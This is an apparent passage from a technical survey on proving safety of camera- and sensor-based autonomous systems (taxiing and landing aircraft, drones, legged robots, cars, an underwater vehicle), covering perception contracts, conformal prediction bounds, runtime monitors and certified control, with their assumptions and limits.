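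The choice of perception network also affects how many cells the tool can prove safe in a given time. A larger network estimated the distance to the obstacle with a mean error of 0.17 m, but the tool could prove only 10 cells safe in about 10 hours. A simpler network had a mean error of 0.38 m, and the tool proved 120 cells safe in the same time. Designers who want a proof therefore have a reason to choose the less accurate network. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their world model to the camera it replaces.

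### A table of the network's mistakes

Another approach replaces the camera and the network together. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran the full-size TaxiNet on 11,108 labeled images from their industrial partner. Its mean error was 1.185 m in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. They sorted positions into five categories and headings into three, and counted how often the network confused one category with another.

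| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The researchers put these percentages into a model in which the aircraft moves in steps and the network's estimate at each step is random. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway by straying more than 8 m from the centerline, or turns more than 35 degrees away from the centerline.

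A calculation with their numbers shows how a failure can arise. An aircraft starts on the centerline, heading straight. There is a 27% chance that a wrong estimate makes the controller turn right. If it does, the aircraft is then to the right of the centerline and heading right. From there, there is a 3.7% chance that another wrong estimate makes it turn right again, which takes it past 35 degrees. The chance of failing this way in the first two steps is therefore about 1%. Failure by turning left twice is far less likely, because the network rarely misjudges a left heading.

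Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera with a statistical assumption that the test images are independent samples of what the network will see in use, and that this distribution doesn't change. Their model also draws a new, independent error at every step, which is hard to reconcile with the shadow problem. In the table, the network mistakes a right heading for straight 37.7% of the time. The chance of five such mistakes in a row is less than 1% if the errors are independent, but a mistake caused by a shadow may last as long as the shadow is in view. Proofs based on image generators don't have this weakness, because they allow any image at every step, including the same misleading one repeatedly.

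The same issue affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added. It checks the network's internal activity for patterns that often accompany large errors, and takes another picture when it finds one. About 82% of the images passed the check, and on those the network classified the heading correctly 76% of the time, up from 70%. If the aircraft gives up after, say, ten failed checks in a row, and failures are independent, it will give up about once in 30 million attempts. But glare that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next nine.

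### Working backward from safety

All these methods start with the camera or the network and check whether the aircraft is safe. Four of the same researchers also tried the reverse in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023). They removed the camera and the network from the model, let the estimates take any value, and computed the weakest assumption about the estimates that keeps the aircraft safe. "Weakest" means that the assumption excludes nothing unnecessarily, so a network satisfies it if and only if the aircraft is safe with that network.

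Their smallest example divides the taxiway into a left strip, a center strip that extends 2.7 m to each side of the centerline, and a right strip. The heading is left, straight or right. At each step, the controller turns left, goes straight or turns right. If the aircraft starts on the centerline and heads straight, it can reach seven situations, and the model gives the result of each command:

| Actual situation | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right |
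|---|---|---|---|
| Center, straight | Left strip, heading left | No change | Right strip, heading right |
| Right strip, heading right | Right strip, straight | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Right strip, straight | Center, heading left | No change | Unsafe |
| Center, heading left | Unsafe | Left strip, heading left | Center, straight |
| Left strip, heading left | Unsafe | Unsafe | Left strip, straight |
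| Left strip, straight | Unsafe | No change | Center, heading right |
| Center, heading right | Center, straight | Right strip, heading right | Unsafe |

In the second row, the aircraft is in the right strip and heading right, so only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates: "right strip, heading right", "right strip, straight" and "center, heading right". The assumption therefore permits only these three. It allows the network to place the aircraft in the center when it is 5 m to the right, as long as the network estimates the heading correctly. An error bound would count that as a large mistake, even though the controller gives the same command.

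The algorithm finds the assumption automatically by working backward from the unsafe outcomes and ruling out each estimate that would make one of them unavoidable. The remaining estimates form the assumption. Engineers can use it to test a network on labeled images, and this test is more lenient than requiring the correct answer every time.

The assumption can also serve as a check while the aircraft is moving. The aircraft needs the camera because its true position is unknown at that point, so Păsăreanu and colleagues computed a second version of the assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. In the small example, this version becomes a monitor with seven states, one for each row of the table. Each estimate determines a command, and each command determines the next row. If the next estimate would lead to an unsafe entry, the monitor stops the aircraft.

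In a sense, this guarantee needs no assumption about the camera. It relies instead on the aircraft starting where the monitor assumes and then moving exactly as the table predicts. The monitor effectively works by dead reckoning, which means calculating a position from a known starting point and the movements since. A gust of wind or a wet patch could therefore put the aircraft in a different row without any change in the estimates.

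The monitor also stops the aircraft often. At the error rates the researchers measured for this coarse model, the chance of a stop within the first two estimates is nearly 8%. They found that this chance approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. Stopping is a reasonable fallback on a taxiway, but an aircraft about to land can't stop.

The method can handle finer divisions. With 101 strips instead of three, the monitor has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute on a laptop. However, this proof, like the others, uses the edge of the taxiway instead of Boeing's limit of 1.5 m.

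### Perception contracts and automated landing

The weakest assumption doesn't account for how the real network behaves, so the network may be unable to satisfy it. A perception contract, a version of H(x) introduced in the first section, starts from data about the network. In each state x, the contract permits a set of outputs M(x). The proof requires conformance, meaning that the real module's outputs always lie in M(x), and correctness, meaning that the system stays safe whichever permitted outputs it receives. Both conditions apply to a stated set of environments, such as positions of the sun, so a contract can be valid in some lighting conditions but not others.

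In their landing study, Li and colleagues used this to find out when a camera-guided aircraft can land safely. The simulated aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m and descends at 3 degrees. A neural network finds certain points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into an estimate of the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes on the way down, and must break off the approach if it leaves them.

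The researchers fit the contract to samples. For each state x, M(x) is a ball whose center is predicted by one regression, and a second regression sets the radius so that the ball contains a given share of the sampled outputs. They wanted to be 99.9% confident that at least 90% of all outputs would lie inside, with a gap of at most one percentage point between the sampled rate and the true rate. That requires about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000.

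If the aircraft could leave the boxes under this contract, the algorithm removed the environments in which the estimates were worst, divided the starting positions into smaller groups and tried again. After 12 rounds it had found a set of lighting conditions under which the correctness condition held, and 92.4% of the sampled outputs satisfied the contract.

The excluded conditions included very dim and very bright ambient light, in which the perception module generally failed. It also failed in nearly ideal ambient light when the sun was at certain angles, because glare hid the points on the runway. At the same sun angles, it worked well in dimmer ambient light. An engineer who tested ambient light and sun angle separately could easily have missed this.

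Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings in the accepted conditions, and all 30 stayed inside the boxes. In the rejected conditions, 8 of 10 landings failed, so the rejections weren't simply too conservative. When they widened the range of starting heights from 118–122 m to 100–140 m, the algorithm classified some starting positions and conditions as unsafe, and all 30 landings simulated from those failed.

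The researchers also applied the method to a racing drone that flies through gates. Its vision system was so sensitive to fog and darkness that they required only 70% conformance. The drone still completed all 20 test flights safely in the accepted conditions, but it failed 19 of 20 flights outside them.

### Correcting the estimate on the way to the controller

A contract gives the set M(x) of possible outputs for a known state x, but during operation the agent knows the output and needs to determine the state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore inverts the contract. For an observation y, the software collects every state x for which y lies in M(x), then passes the most dangerous one to the controller as if it were the true state. If a car's camera estimates that the vehicle ahead is 20 m away, and the true distance could be anything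 from 14 to 25 m, the car behaves as though it were 14 m.

They tested this on simulated cars rather than aircraft. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers, and in each the car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a vehicle in front. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the 9 in clear weather were safe with standard neural networks for detecting lanes and vehicles. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and those trips took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

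Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system is safe under two conditions. One is conformance, which here means that the true state is always among the candidates. Their software learns the candidates from about 5,000 examples, and on test data the true state was among them 91.2% of the time. The researchers found violations of conformance in the logs of all 12 scenarios that remained unsafe.

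The other condition is that any command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. This is plausible for the distance to the vehicle ahead, because braking for the shortest possible distance also works for longer ones. It is less plausible for position in the lane, because a car that could be near either edge is like the drone in the previous section, for which no single command suited every possible position.

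### Conformance is tested, not proved

The main objection to perception contracts is that the safety theorem requires every estimate to conform to the contract, and in the experiments some don't. In the 30 simulated landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates conformed. That leaves an average of roughly 14 nonconforming estimates per landing, so the theorem strictly applied to few of these landings, if any. Still, only one aircraft left the region that the analysis had predicted, and it stayed inside the boxes.

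The likely explanation is that an isolated bad estimate does little harm, because the next good one corrects the course. Fourteen bad estimates in a row just before touchdown could be dangerous. A conformance rate doesn't distinguish the two cases, and a cause like glare tends to produce consecutive bad estimates. Thirty safe landings are also compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%.

There is also a smaller statistical problem. The sample-size formula assumes the contract is fixed before sampling, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it uses to measure conformance. This probably makes little difference with 40,000 samples and a simple regression.

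Păsăreanu and colleagues raise a related objection to this line of work in their analysis of TaxiNet's error table. They argue that the probability that the contract describes the network correctly doesn't give the probability that the whole system is safe. They are right about the landing study, where nobody has derived the chance of a safe landing from the 92.4% figure.

Li and colleagues, who develop contracts, concede that perception modules in real environments are unlikely to conform to them perfectly, and that the conformance figures they report are meaningful only while the distribution of states and environments stays the same. Miao and colleagues add that any method that learns a contract from data will face the same problem. Both groups essentially argue that the alternatives are worse. The perception software in the landing study is far too complex for current verification tools,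 and without a contract engineers would have no specification to test it against. That is a good reason to use contracts in testing, but it doesn't make the result a proof about a real aircraft.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) derives the error bound without relying on data. Runway markings and traffic signs are flat and have a known shape, so a formula based on the camera's geometry can give the pixels a marking fills when seen from a given position and orientation. The researchers write this formula as a neural network whose parameters come from the camera and the marking, with no training. They use it to train a second network that estimates the camera's position and orientation, and to prove a limit on that network's error, including for images it never saw in training.

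The limit is valid only if the whole marking is in view, positions that produce the same image lie close together, and the picture, once reduced to black and white, differs from the ideal one by no more than a set amount. Santa Cruz and colleagues tested their estimator on images of a traffic sign from a real camera, and the errors were within the limit. For a runway in use, someone would still have to find out how many pixels glare, rain or worn paint can change.

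## Robots whose sensing error is bounded from data

Guaranteeing that a robot will stop before it hits a wall requires a limit on its sensing error. For a camera, engineers usually have to estimate that limit from examples. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, did this for a quadcopter (a four-rotor drone) that used a camera to find its landing pad. They trained a small neural network that takes the drone's state and the camera's estimate of the pad's position and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. They call this mapping an inverse perception contract, and it is similar to the inverted contract that Miao and colleagues used for cars.

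The researchers collected 5,000 examples by flying the drone around a pad whose position they had measured. The training objective penalizes ellipsoids that miss the true position. It also penalizes large ellipsoids, because one the size of the room would always contain it. Most of the camera's error came from timing, because the drone got its own position from a motion-capture system that wasn't synchronized with the camera. In flight, it therefore combined an old picture with a newer position.

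To land safely, the drone had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm long, 10 cm wide and 5 cm high at the pad. If the ellipsoid fit in a box of that size, the drone landed. Otherwise it flew to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measured again. The drone landed safely in all ten trials, each with the pad in a random place. A controller that followed the same steps with a negligibly small ellipsoid always acted on its first measurement, and it failed nine times out of ten.

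In a separate flight test, the true position fell outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements. The researchers then increased the camera delay by raising the number of buffered images from one to five, and the rate rose to 11.05% because the network had learned the errors of only one camera setting.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the miss rate, but part of that limit grows with the number of network parameters per training example. The network has about 11,000 parameters, more than twice the number of examples, so the limit is probably above 100% and therefore useless here, and the useful evidence comes from the flight test.

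### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a limit that doesn't depend on the size of the network. Suppose engineers want a bound that a robot's distance error will stay within 90% of the time. They take one measurement in each of 19 rooms where they know the true distance, and the 19 absolute errors are the calibration scores. With n scores and a target coverage of 1 − α, the bound is the kth smallest score, where

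> k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Here k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest errors were 22, 31 and 58 cm, the bound would be the 18th smallest error, 31 cm.

The robot then enters a 20th room. If nothing sets this room apart from the others, the robot's error there is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors. It exceeds the 18th smallest calibration error, 31 cm, only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a 2/20 chance. The new error is therefore within 31 cm with a probability of 90%.

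This argument works for any perception software and any pattern of errors, but inaccurate software gets a wide bound. The number of examples limits the coverage engineers can promise with a finite bound. For 99% coverage, k would be 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the rule gives an infinite bound. A finite bound requires at least 99 rooms.

The condition that nothing sets the new room apart is called exchangeability. It means that every ordering of the 20 errors is equally likely. Independent samples from one fixed distribution meet this condition, but errors that grow as a lens gets dirtier do not, because the newest error tends to be the largest.

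### What the 90% is an average of

The 90% is an average over both the new room and the sets of 19 rooms that the engineers might have picked. In practice they calibrate once and keep the result, so if they happened to pick easy rooms, the same too-small bound applies in every later room. For continuous, independent errors, 42% of calibration sets of this size give a true coverage below 90%, and 8% give one below 80%.

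Engineers can correct for this by using more examples and setting a coverage target higher than they need. With 400 examples, a target of 89% gives 99% confidence that the true coverage is at least 85%.

A bound can have high coverage overall but much lower coverage in a particular situation. Suppose 80% of a robot's images are taken in daytime and 20% at dusk. If the bound always holds in daytime but only half the time at dusk, its overall coverage is 90%, but a robot that works only at dusk gets 50%. More data doesn't fix this. Angelopoulos and Bates explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) that no method can guarantee coverage in every situation for arbitrary continuous distributions. Engineers can calibrate separately for a few situations chosen in advance, if they have enough examples of each. They can also let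 the bound vary with the robot's state, as *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) does, because perception errors often depend on where the robot is.

The quadcopter's 0.19% has the same weakness. It is an average over all measurements in the test flight, but the drone lands only when its measurements have small ellipsoids. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the small ellipsoids miss.

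### The robot chooses what it sees

A robot's planner decides where the robot goes, and so which images its camera takes. Suppose engineers let a robot drive around a furnished room, record its sensing errors and calculate a bound of 30 cm. To allow for errors of this size, the planner keeps the robot farther from chairs, so the camera sees them from new angles, where the errors may be larger. The engineers can record new images and recalibrate, but then the bound changes, and so the robot's path changes again.

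Even on a fixed path, consecutive images are nearly identical, so a thousand images from one room may provide little more information than one. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to set alarm thresholds for a two-armed robot, acknowledges that such data are not exchangeable. It adds that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior also shift the data, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in use.

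### One score for each room

*Perceive With Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by treating a whole room as one example. The robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, has to cross a room without hitting the chairs. A pre-trained network, 3DETR, draws boxes around the obstacles it detects in the robot's depth images, and calibration adds a margin to every side of every box.

The researchers generated 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m square with one to five chairs. Their software scored each room by the smallest margin at which the boxes covered every visible part of every chair from every robot position in a fixed set. Because this margin is large enough for the worst view, the planner can choose any of these positions without affecting the guarantee. The rooms are exchangeable even though the images along a path are not.

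The researchers wanted 99% confidence that the robot would miss part of an obstacle in at most 15% of rooms, and the quantile rule gave a margin of 75 cm. For comparison, they calibrated on the average over both views and rooms, which gave a margin of 5 cm.

A 75 cm margin around every box would block most gaps between chairs. The robot therefore combines its views, and treats a spot as occupied only if every view so far has marked it so. This is safe when all the views are correct at once, which the room score provides. If the guarantee covered only single images, one bad view could permanently delete a real chair from the map.

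In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot never collided and reached its goal in 90% of rooms, although it missed part of an obstacle in 7%. The researchers also tested a robot that widened each box according to the detector's own confidence, without calibration. It reached its goal in 97% of rooms, but missed part of an obstacle in 67% and collided in 3%.

Another test made the planner put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal. The share of rooms with a missed obstacle rose from 54% to 64% with the margin based on average views, and from 0% to 2% with the room-based margin. Collisions under the average-based margin fell from 14% to 2%, which is possible because the robot's sensing can miss a chair without the robot walking into it.

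The researchers then took both margins to real rooms.

| Speed | Rooms | Collisions, room-based margin | Collisions, average-based margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 30 | 10% | 50% |
| 1.5 m/s | 15 | 20% | 66.7% |

The room-based margin was clearly safer, but these trials can't confirm the promised 85% safety rate. With 27 safe runs out of 30, the true rate could be as low as about 76%. At the higher speed, the robot collided in three of 15 rooms. That 20% rate is above the permitted 15%, but the excess could easily be chance. At that speed, the robot reached its goal in only 53.3% of rooms with the room-based margin, compared with 33.3% with the average-based margin.

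Strictly, the theorem didn't cover these trials, because the 30 real rooms held four to eight chairs, while the simulated rooms held one to five, and the researchers hadn't used the real chair models in calibration. Depth images differ less between simulation and reality than color images do, which probably helped. In the slower trials, the robot missed an obstacle in about two rooms but collided in three, so at least one collision probably had another cause. The proof assumes that the robot knows its own position and that the planner accounts correctly for how the robot moves.

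The margin can also be too large. When the simulated chairs stood at odd angles, boxes aligned with the walls fitted them poorly, so the margin rose to 1.10 m and the robot often got stuck. Mei and colleagues replaced the boxes with a network that predicts which points in space are occupied and calibrated it the same way. The robot then reached its goal at least 40% more often, still without collisions.

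This approach assumes that rooms, rather than images, are exchangeable, which is more plausible as long as the calibration rooms resemble the ones where the robot will work. It also assumes that obstacles don't move. The guarantee is still an average over rooms, so someone whose living room is among the unlucky 15% may see the robot fail there every day. Guaranteeing a very low failure rate also takes a lot of data. To be 99% confident that the robot misses an obstacle in at most one room in 10,000, the engineers would need about 46,000 calibration rooms, even if they set the margin by the worst of them.

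### Updating the bound during operation

Instead of relying on old examples, a robot can adjust its bound as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give a simple rule. Let α be the desired miss rate and αₜ the miss rate that the software aims for at step t. After each prediction, the software learns whether the true value was outside its bound (errₜ = 1) or inside it (errₜ = 0), and then sets

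> αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The experiments use α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. With these values, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next bound, and a success raises αₜ by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the miss rate settles at one in ten.

The proof makes no assumption about where the data come from. After T steps, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ). If α₁ is also 0.1, this limit is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 points after 10,000. A robot that makes ten predictions a second takes almost 17 minutes to complete 10,000 steps.

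Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on stock market volatility, where the true value is known the next day. Their adaptive bounds stayed close to 90% coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae through the 2008 financial crisis, while fixed bounds fell far below it. A robot that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second can also check its prediction soon, provided it then sees the pedestrian accurately. But a robot that misjudges its distance to a glass door may not find out until it touches the glass. The rule therefore depends on reliable feedback, which is an assumption about the perception channel.

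A long-run miss rate also doesn't distinguish isolated misses from many in a row, a weakness it shares with the conformance rates in the landing study. *CoCoNav* (2026), which uses a related update to steer a robot through crowds, still guarantees only a long-run miss rate, and only under certain conditions.

### Allowing for a limited shift

Engineers can also keep the fixed calibration set and assume that the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between calibration and use. Statisticians call the largest such difference the total variation distance. The chance that an error exceeds the bound can then rise from α to at most α + ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this for software that decides when to stop a long calculation, and the same reasoning applies to a robot.

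If ρ is 0.05 in the example with 19 rooms, the 31 cm bound guarantees 85% coverage. To keep 90% coverage, the engineers have to calibrate for 95%, so they have to use the largest error, 58 cm. If ρ is 0.1, no finite bound from 19 examples is enough to guarantee 90%.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that ρ cannot be determined without prior knowledge, so they assume that the shift depends on something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for each value of that quantity, calibrate on these synthetic errors, and add an allowance for the model's inaccuracy. They estimate the allowance from a small amount of real data, or from data from similar conditions if they have none for the present one.

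The researchers tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. They used ten environments with increasingly different obstacle paths. With the allowance, the vehicle had almost no collisions and the bounds met the 90% target in all ten. With fixed calibration data, it collided often when it followed a single plan made at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many of these collisions even where coverage was poor, so feedback can partly make up for a bad bound. But the researchers had trained the generative model on every second environment, and each of the other five was close to one of those, so the test is weak evidence about conditions unlike any in the training data.

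If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can reweight the calibration examples instead. For instance, when dusk images are twice as common in use as in calibration, each error at dusk counts for more. Gibbs and Candès point out that this requires knowing accurately how much more likely each input has become, and that the relation between inputs and true values must stay the same. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that the necessary quantities are hard to evaluate in practice when the data have many dimensions, as camera images do.

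*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses calibration data from similar-looking places to prove coverage in an environment for which it has no data. The guarantee applies to errors in predicting the robot's motion rather than errors in perception. The designer has to assume that places that look alike to the software produce similar errors, which can fail when black ice looks like wet asphalt.

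### When people react to the robot

Pedestrians respond to what a vehicle does. If a car drives more assertively because its error bound has shrunk, pedestrians may behave differently, and the data used to calculate the bound will then be out of date. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* by changing the plan in small steps.

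The car starts with a safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted path that is large enough to be safe. It drives the same plan many times, and conformal prediction gives the radius q that would have been enough for that plan. The next plan can't simply use q, because the pedestrian may react to it differently. Suppose that changing the radius by 1 m changes anyone else's path by at most κ meters. The new radius then has to satisfy

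> r_new ≥ q + κ|r_new − r_old|.

If q is smaller than the old radius, the smallest solution is (q + κr_old) / (1 + κ). In a simulation with six drones, the radius began at 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The first update reduced the radius to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 m, and by the fifth it was 1.02 m.

In the researchers' simulation, a pedestrian moves away from the car, but the car's predictor doesn't account for this reaction. With the allowance for reactions, coverage stayed at the 90% target while the radius shrank. When the researchers recalibrated after each plan without the allowance, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. No method caused a collision in the drone simulation because the other drones had learned to avoid everyone, so only the pedestrian test shows that the allowance matters.

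The guarantee now depends on a safe starting radius and on κ. A real pedestrian may step into the road because a car slows down slightly, and such an abrupt decision doesn't fit a limit proportional to the change in the plan. The proof that the radius converges also requires κ to be below 1/3. The drone simulation used 0.6, so the theorem doesn't explain the convergence observed there.

Later work has kept this structure. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to groups of machines, where updating the safety margins changes how all of them behave. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends it to controllers that use barrier functions. A bound calibrated under one controller carries over to the next only if the designer can limit, before the new controller runs, how much the switch will increase the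 errors.

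## Checking the assumptions while the machine runs

An error bound that engineers set in advance may be wrong on a particular day. A monitor can warn of this during operation, but it usually has to rely on the same imperfect observations as the agent. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues study this problem for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the ocean floor.

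The vehicle has a side sonar, which gives its distance and heading relative to the pipeline, and a front sonar, which detects obstacles. Neural networks interpret the sonar images, and another network steers. The researchers used verification software to compute which states the vehicle can reach and check that it doesn't lose the pipeline or hit an obstacle. The perception network was too complex to include, so they assumed that the errors in its readings stay within a bound. Murky water can break that assumption, and a strong current can break their assumption about how the vehicle responds to commands.

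### Which assumptions matter at a given moment

The proof relies on these assumptions, among others:

- A1: The vehicle is in a state for which the proof succeeded.
- A2: It moves as the model predicts.
- A3: The measured distance to an obstacle is accurate to within a bound.
- A4: The readings of the pipeline are accurate to within a bound.
- A5: The detector misses no obstacles.
- A6: The detector reports no obstacles that aren't there.

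An alarm for every violation would go off too often, because some violations are harmless at the time. If the detector reports no obstacle, the controller doesn't use the obstacle distance, so A3 and A6 are irrelevant. If it does report one, A5 is irrelevant. The guarantee therefore holds if

> no obstacle is reported, and A1, A2, A4 and A5 are true; or
> an obstacle is reported, and A1, A2, A3, A4 and A6 are true.

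(The formula printed in the paper has A5 and A6 the other way round, but the explanation next to it supports this version.)

Each assumption has a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption is true. The monitor can't check A3 directly, for example, because the true distance to the obstacle is unknown. The researchers call the estimate a confidence. Confidences are well calibrated if assumptions with a confidence of 80% turn out to be true 80% of the time. Since the vehicle may stay safe even when an assumption fails, the probability that the relevant assumptions are all true is a lower bound on the probability of safety.

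### Combining two confidences

Suppose the water is murky 20% of the time. A4 and A5 are each true 95% of the time in clear water and 40% of the time in murky water. Overall, each is true 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84% of the time.

If the two were independent, both would be true 0.84² = 71% of the time. In fact murky water tends to break both at once, so they are both true more often than that:

> 0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 75%.

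Multiplying the confidences is too cautious here, but it would be too optimistic if the violations never coincided. At least one assumption would then be violated 16% + 16% = 32% of the time, so both would be true only 68% of the time. A designer who knows nothing about how the violations are related can claim only 68%.

A shared cause is more dangerous when the sensors are supposed to back each other up. Suppose the vehicle needs only one of two sonars, and each fails 16% of the time in the pattern above. If the failures were independent, both sonars would fail together 2.6% of the time. With the shared cause, they fail together 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 7.4% of the time.

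The follow-up paper, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021), describes the independence assumption as conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. This is right for redundant sensors but seems backwards for two assumptions that must both be true, because a shared cause makes the product of their probabilities lower than the actual probability that both hold.

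### The pipeline experiment

The follow-up paper tests a simpler version with two assumptions and no obstacles. A simulated vehicle heads toward the pipeline and must turn sharply left before it comes within 10 m. Some runs started from positions and headings that the proof didn't cover. In about a third of runs, a fin got stuck, which limited how sharply the vehicle could turn.

One monitor tracked many possible positions and headings of the vehicle and reported what share of them the proof covered. The other tested whether the last four observations fitted the model of the vehicle and its sensors. Ruchkin and colleagues combined the two monitors' confidences in several ways and checked how well each combination predicted whether the vehicle would stay between 10 and 50 m from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds.

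| Monitor | Chance of ranking a safe moment above an unsafe one | Average calibration error | Largest overestimate of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and heading only | 79.6% | 11 points | 32 points |
| Fit with the model only | 65.9% | 24 points | 32 points |
| Product of the two | 82.1% | 11 points | 18 points |
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 8 points | 14 points |
| Bayesian combination | 91.7% | 14 points | 22 points |
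| Product, tuned for caution | 81.8% | 31 points | none |

The product ranked moments only slightly better than the position monitor alone, but its worst overestimate was much smaller. The Bayesian method ranked them best, though it needs data in which both monitors and both assumptions appear together. Cautious tuning removed the overestimates but made the confidences much too low on average. The tuning didn't work in a second test, with a simulated car climbing a hill, where the product remained overconfident specifically in predictions above 90%. The researchers suggest using such a monitor for early warning rather than for the final decision about safety.

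The predictions also worked because the assumptions were closely tied to safety. When an assumption failed, the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time. The 3,880 data points came from just 194 runs. The only problems the researchers introduced were bad starting positions and stuck fins, so the experiment provides little evidence about murky water.

### Comparing modules with one another

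Another way to find errors is to look for contradictions within the perception system. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) describes four types of test. They check whether a module's input is physically possible, whether two modules agree about the same scene, whether a combined estimate fits the measurements used to compute it, and whether successive outputs are compatible. For example, a car can't move 50 m between two GPS readings a tenth of a second apart.

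The theory comes from research on computers whose processors test each other. A system is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module when at most κ are faulty. With n modules, κ can be at most (n − 1)/2, so the faulty modules must be a minority. At least κ modules must also test each module, and there must be enough tests between groups of modules.

Suppose a truck blocks the road, and a car compares its camera, lidar and radar in pairs. With three modules, κ is at most 1. If only the camera misses the truck, both tests that involve the camera fail, while the lidar and radar agree. If at most one sensor is faulty, it must be the camera. But the same pattern appears if the lidar and radar both miss the truck and the camera detects it, and the diagnosis then wrongly identifies the only correct sensor as faulty. If all three miss the truck, every test passes.

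Two components can realistically make the same mistake. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives the example of two image classifiers trained on similar data that assign the same wrong label. Comparing their outputs can't detect this error, however many times the software repeats the comparison.

The 2021 study recreated a crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit an overturned truck. In simulation, Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, failed to detect the truck in 14 of 20 runs and crashed in all 14. The monitor would have prevented nearly all of these crashes, and its warnings came about four seconds before impact on average. In rain, 8.5% of its critical alarms were false, because Apollo sometimes detected wet patches of road as obstacles. At noon in clear weather, 5% were false with traffic in the neighboring lanes and none were false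 without it.

Combining tests from successive moments raised κ from 1 to 2 for obstacle detection. The gain is smaller than it sounds because the theory counts each run of a module separately, so a camera that fails twice in a row already counts as two faults.

When the researchers fed false GPS readings to the car, the monitor always detected a fault, but it identified the faulty modules in only 46% of cases, and never when it used data from a single moment. The false readings also corrupted the combined position estimate, so there were two faults in a system that could identify one.

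The 2022 paper allows for tests that sometimes miss a fault or indicate one that isn't there. On Apollo's obstacle detection, its best method for a single moment was 93.3% accurate, compared with 92.4% for a simple rule that always attributes a disagreement to the less trusted sensor. With two successive moments, the more elaborate method was 93.6% accurate and the simple rule 90.2%.

### Evidence that a small program can check

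A monitor that interprets sensor data itself may need software as complex as the software it is supposed to check. In *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), the main controller, which may use neural networks, instead proposes an action and submits a certificate containing sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. A small checker examines the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate. The checker can be small because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

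The main example is a car driving through falling snow. Its lidar picks up reflections from snowflakes as well as obstacles. To keep driving, the controller filters out the snow and submits the remaining points to the checker. The checker confirms that every point is beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points extend across the lane, and that no gap between neighboring points is too large. Each point is evidence that the laser beam traveled that far without hitting anything. An obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps would block at least one of these beams, so no such obstacle can be within the stopping distance.

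If the controller wrongly removes points that belong to a fallen branch, it leaves a hole, and the checker rejects the certificate. The researchers tried this on a model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The checker has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries, and the researchers proved by hand that the checker's code meets its specification.

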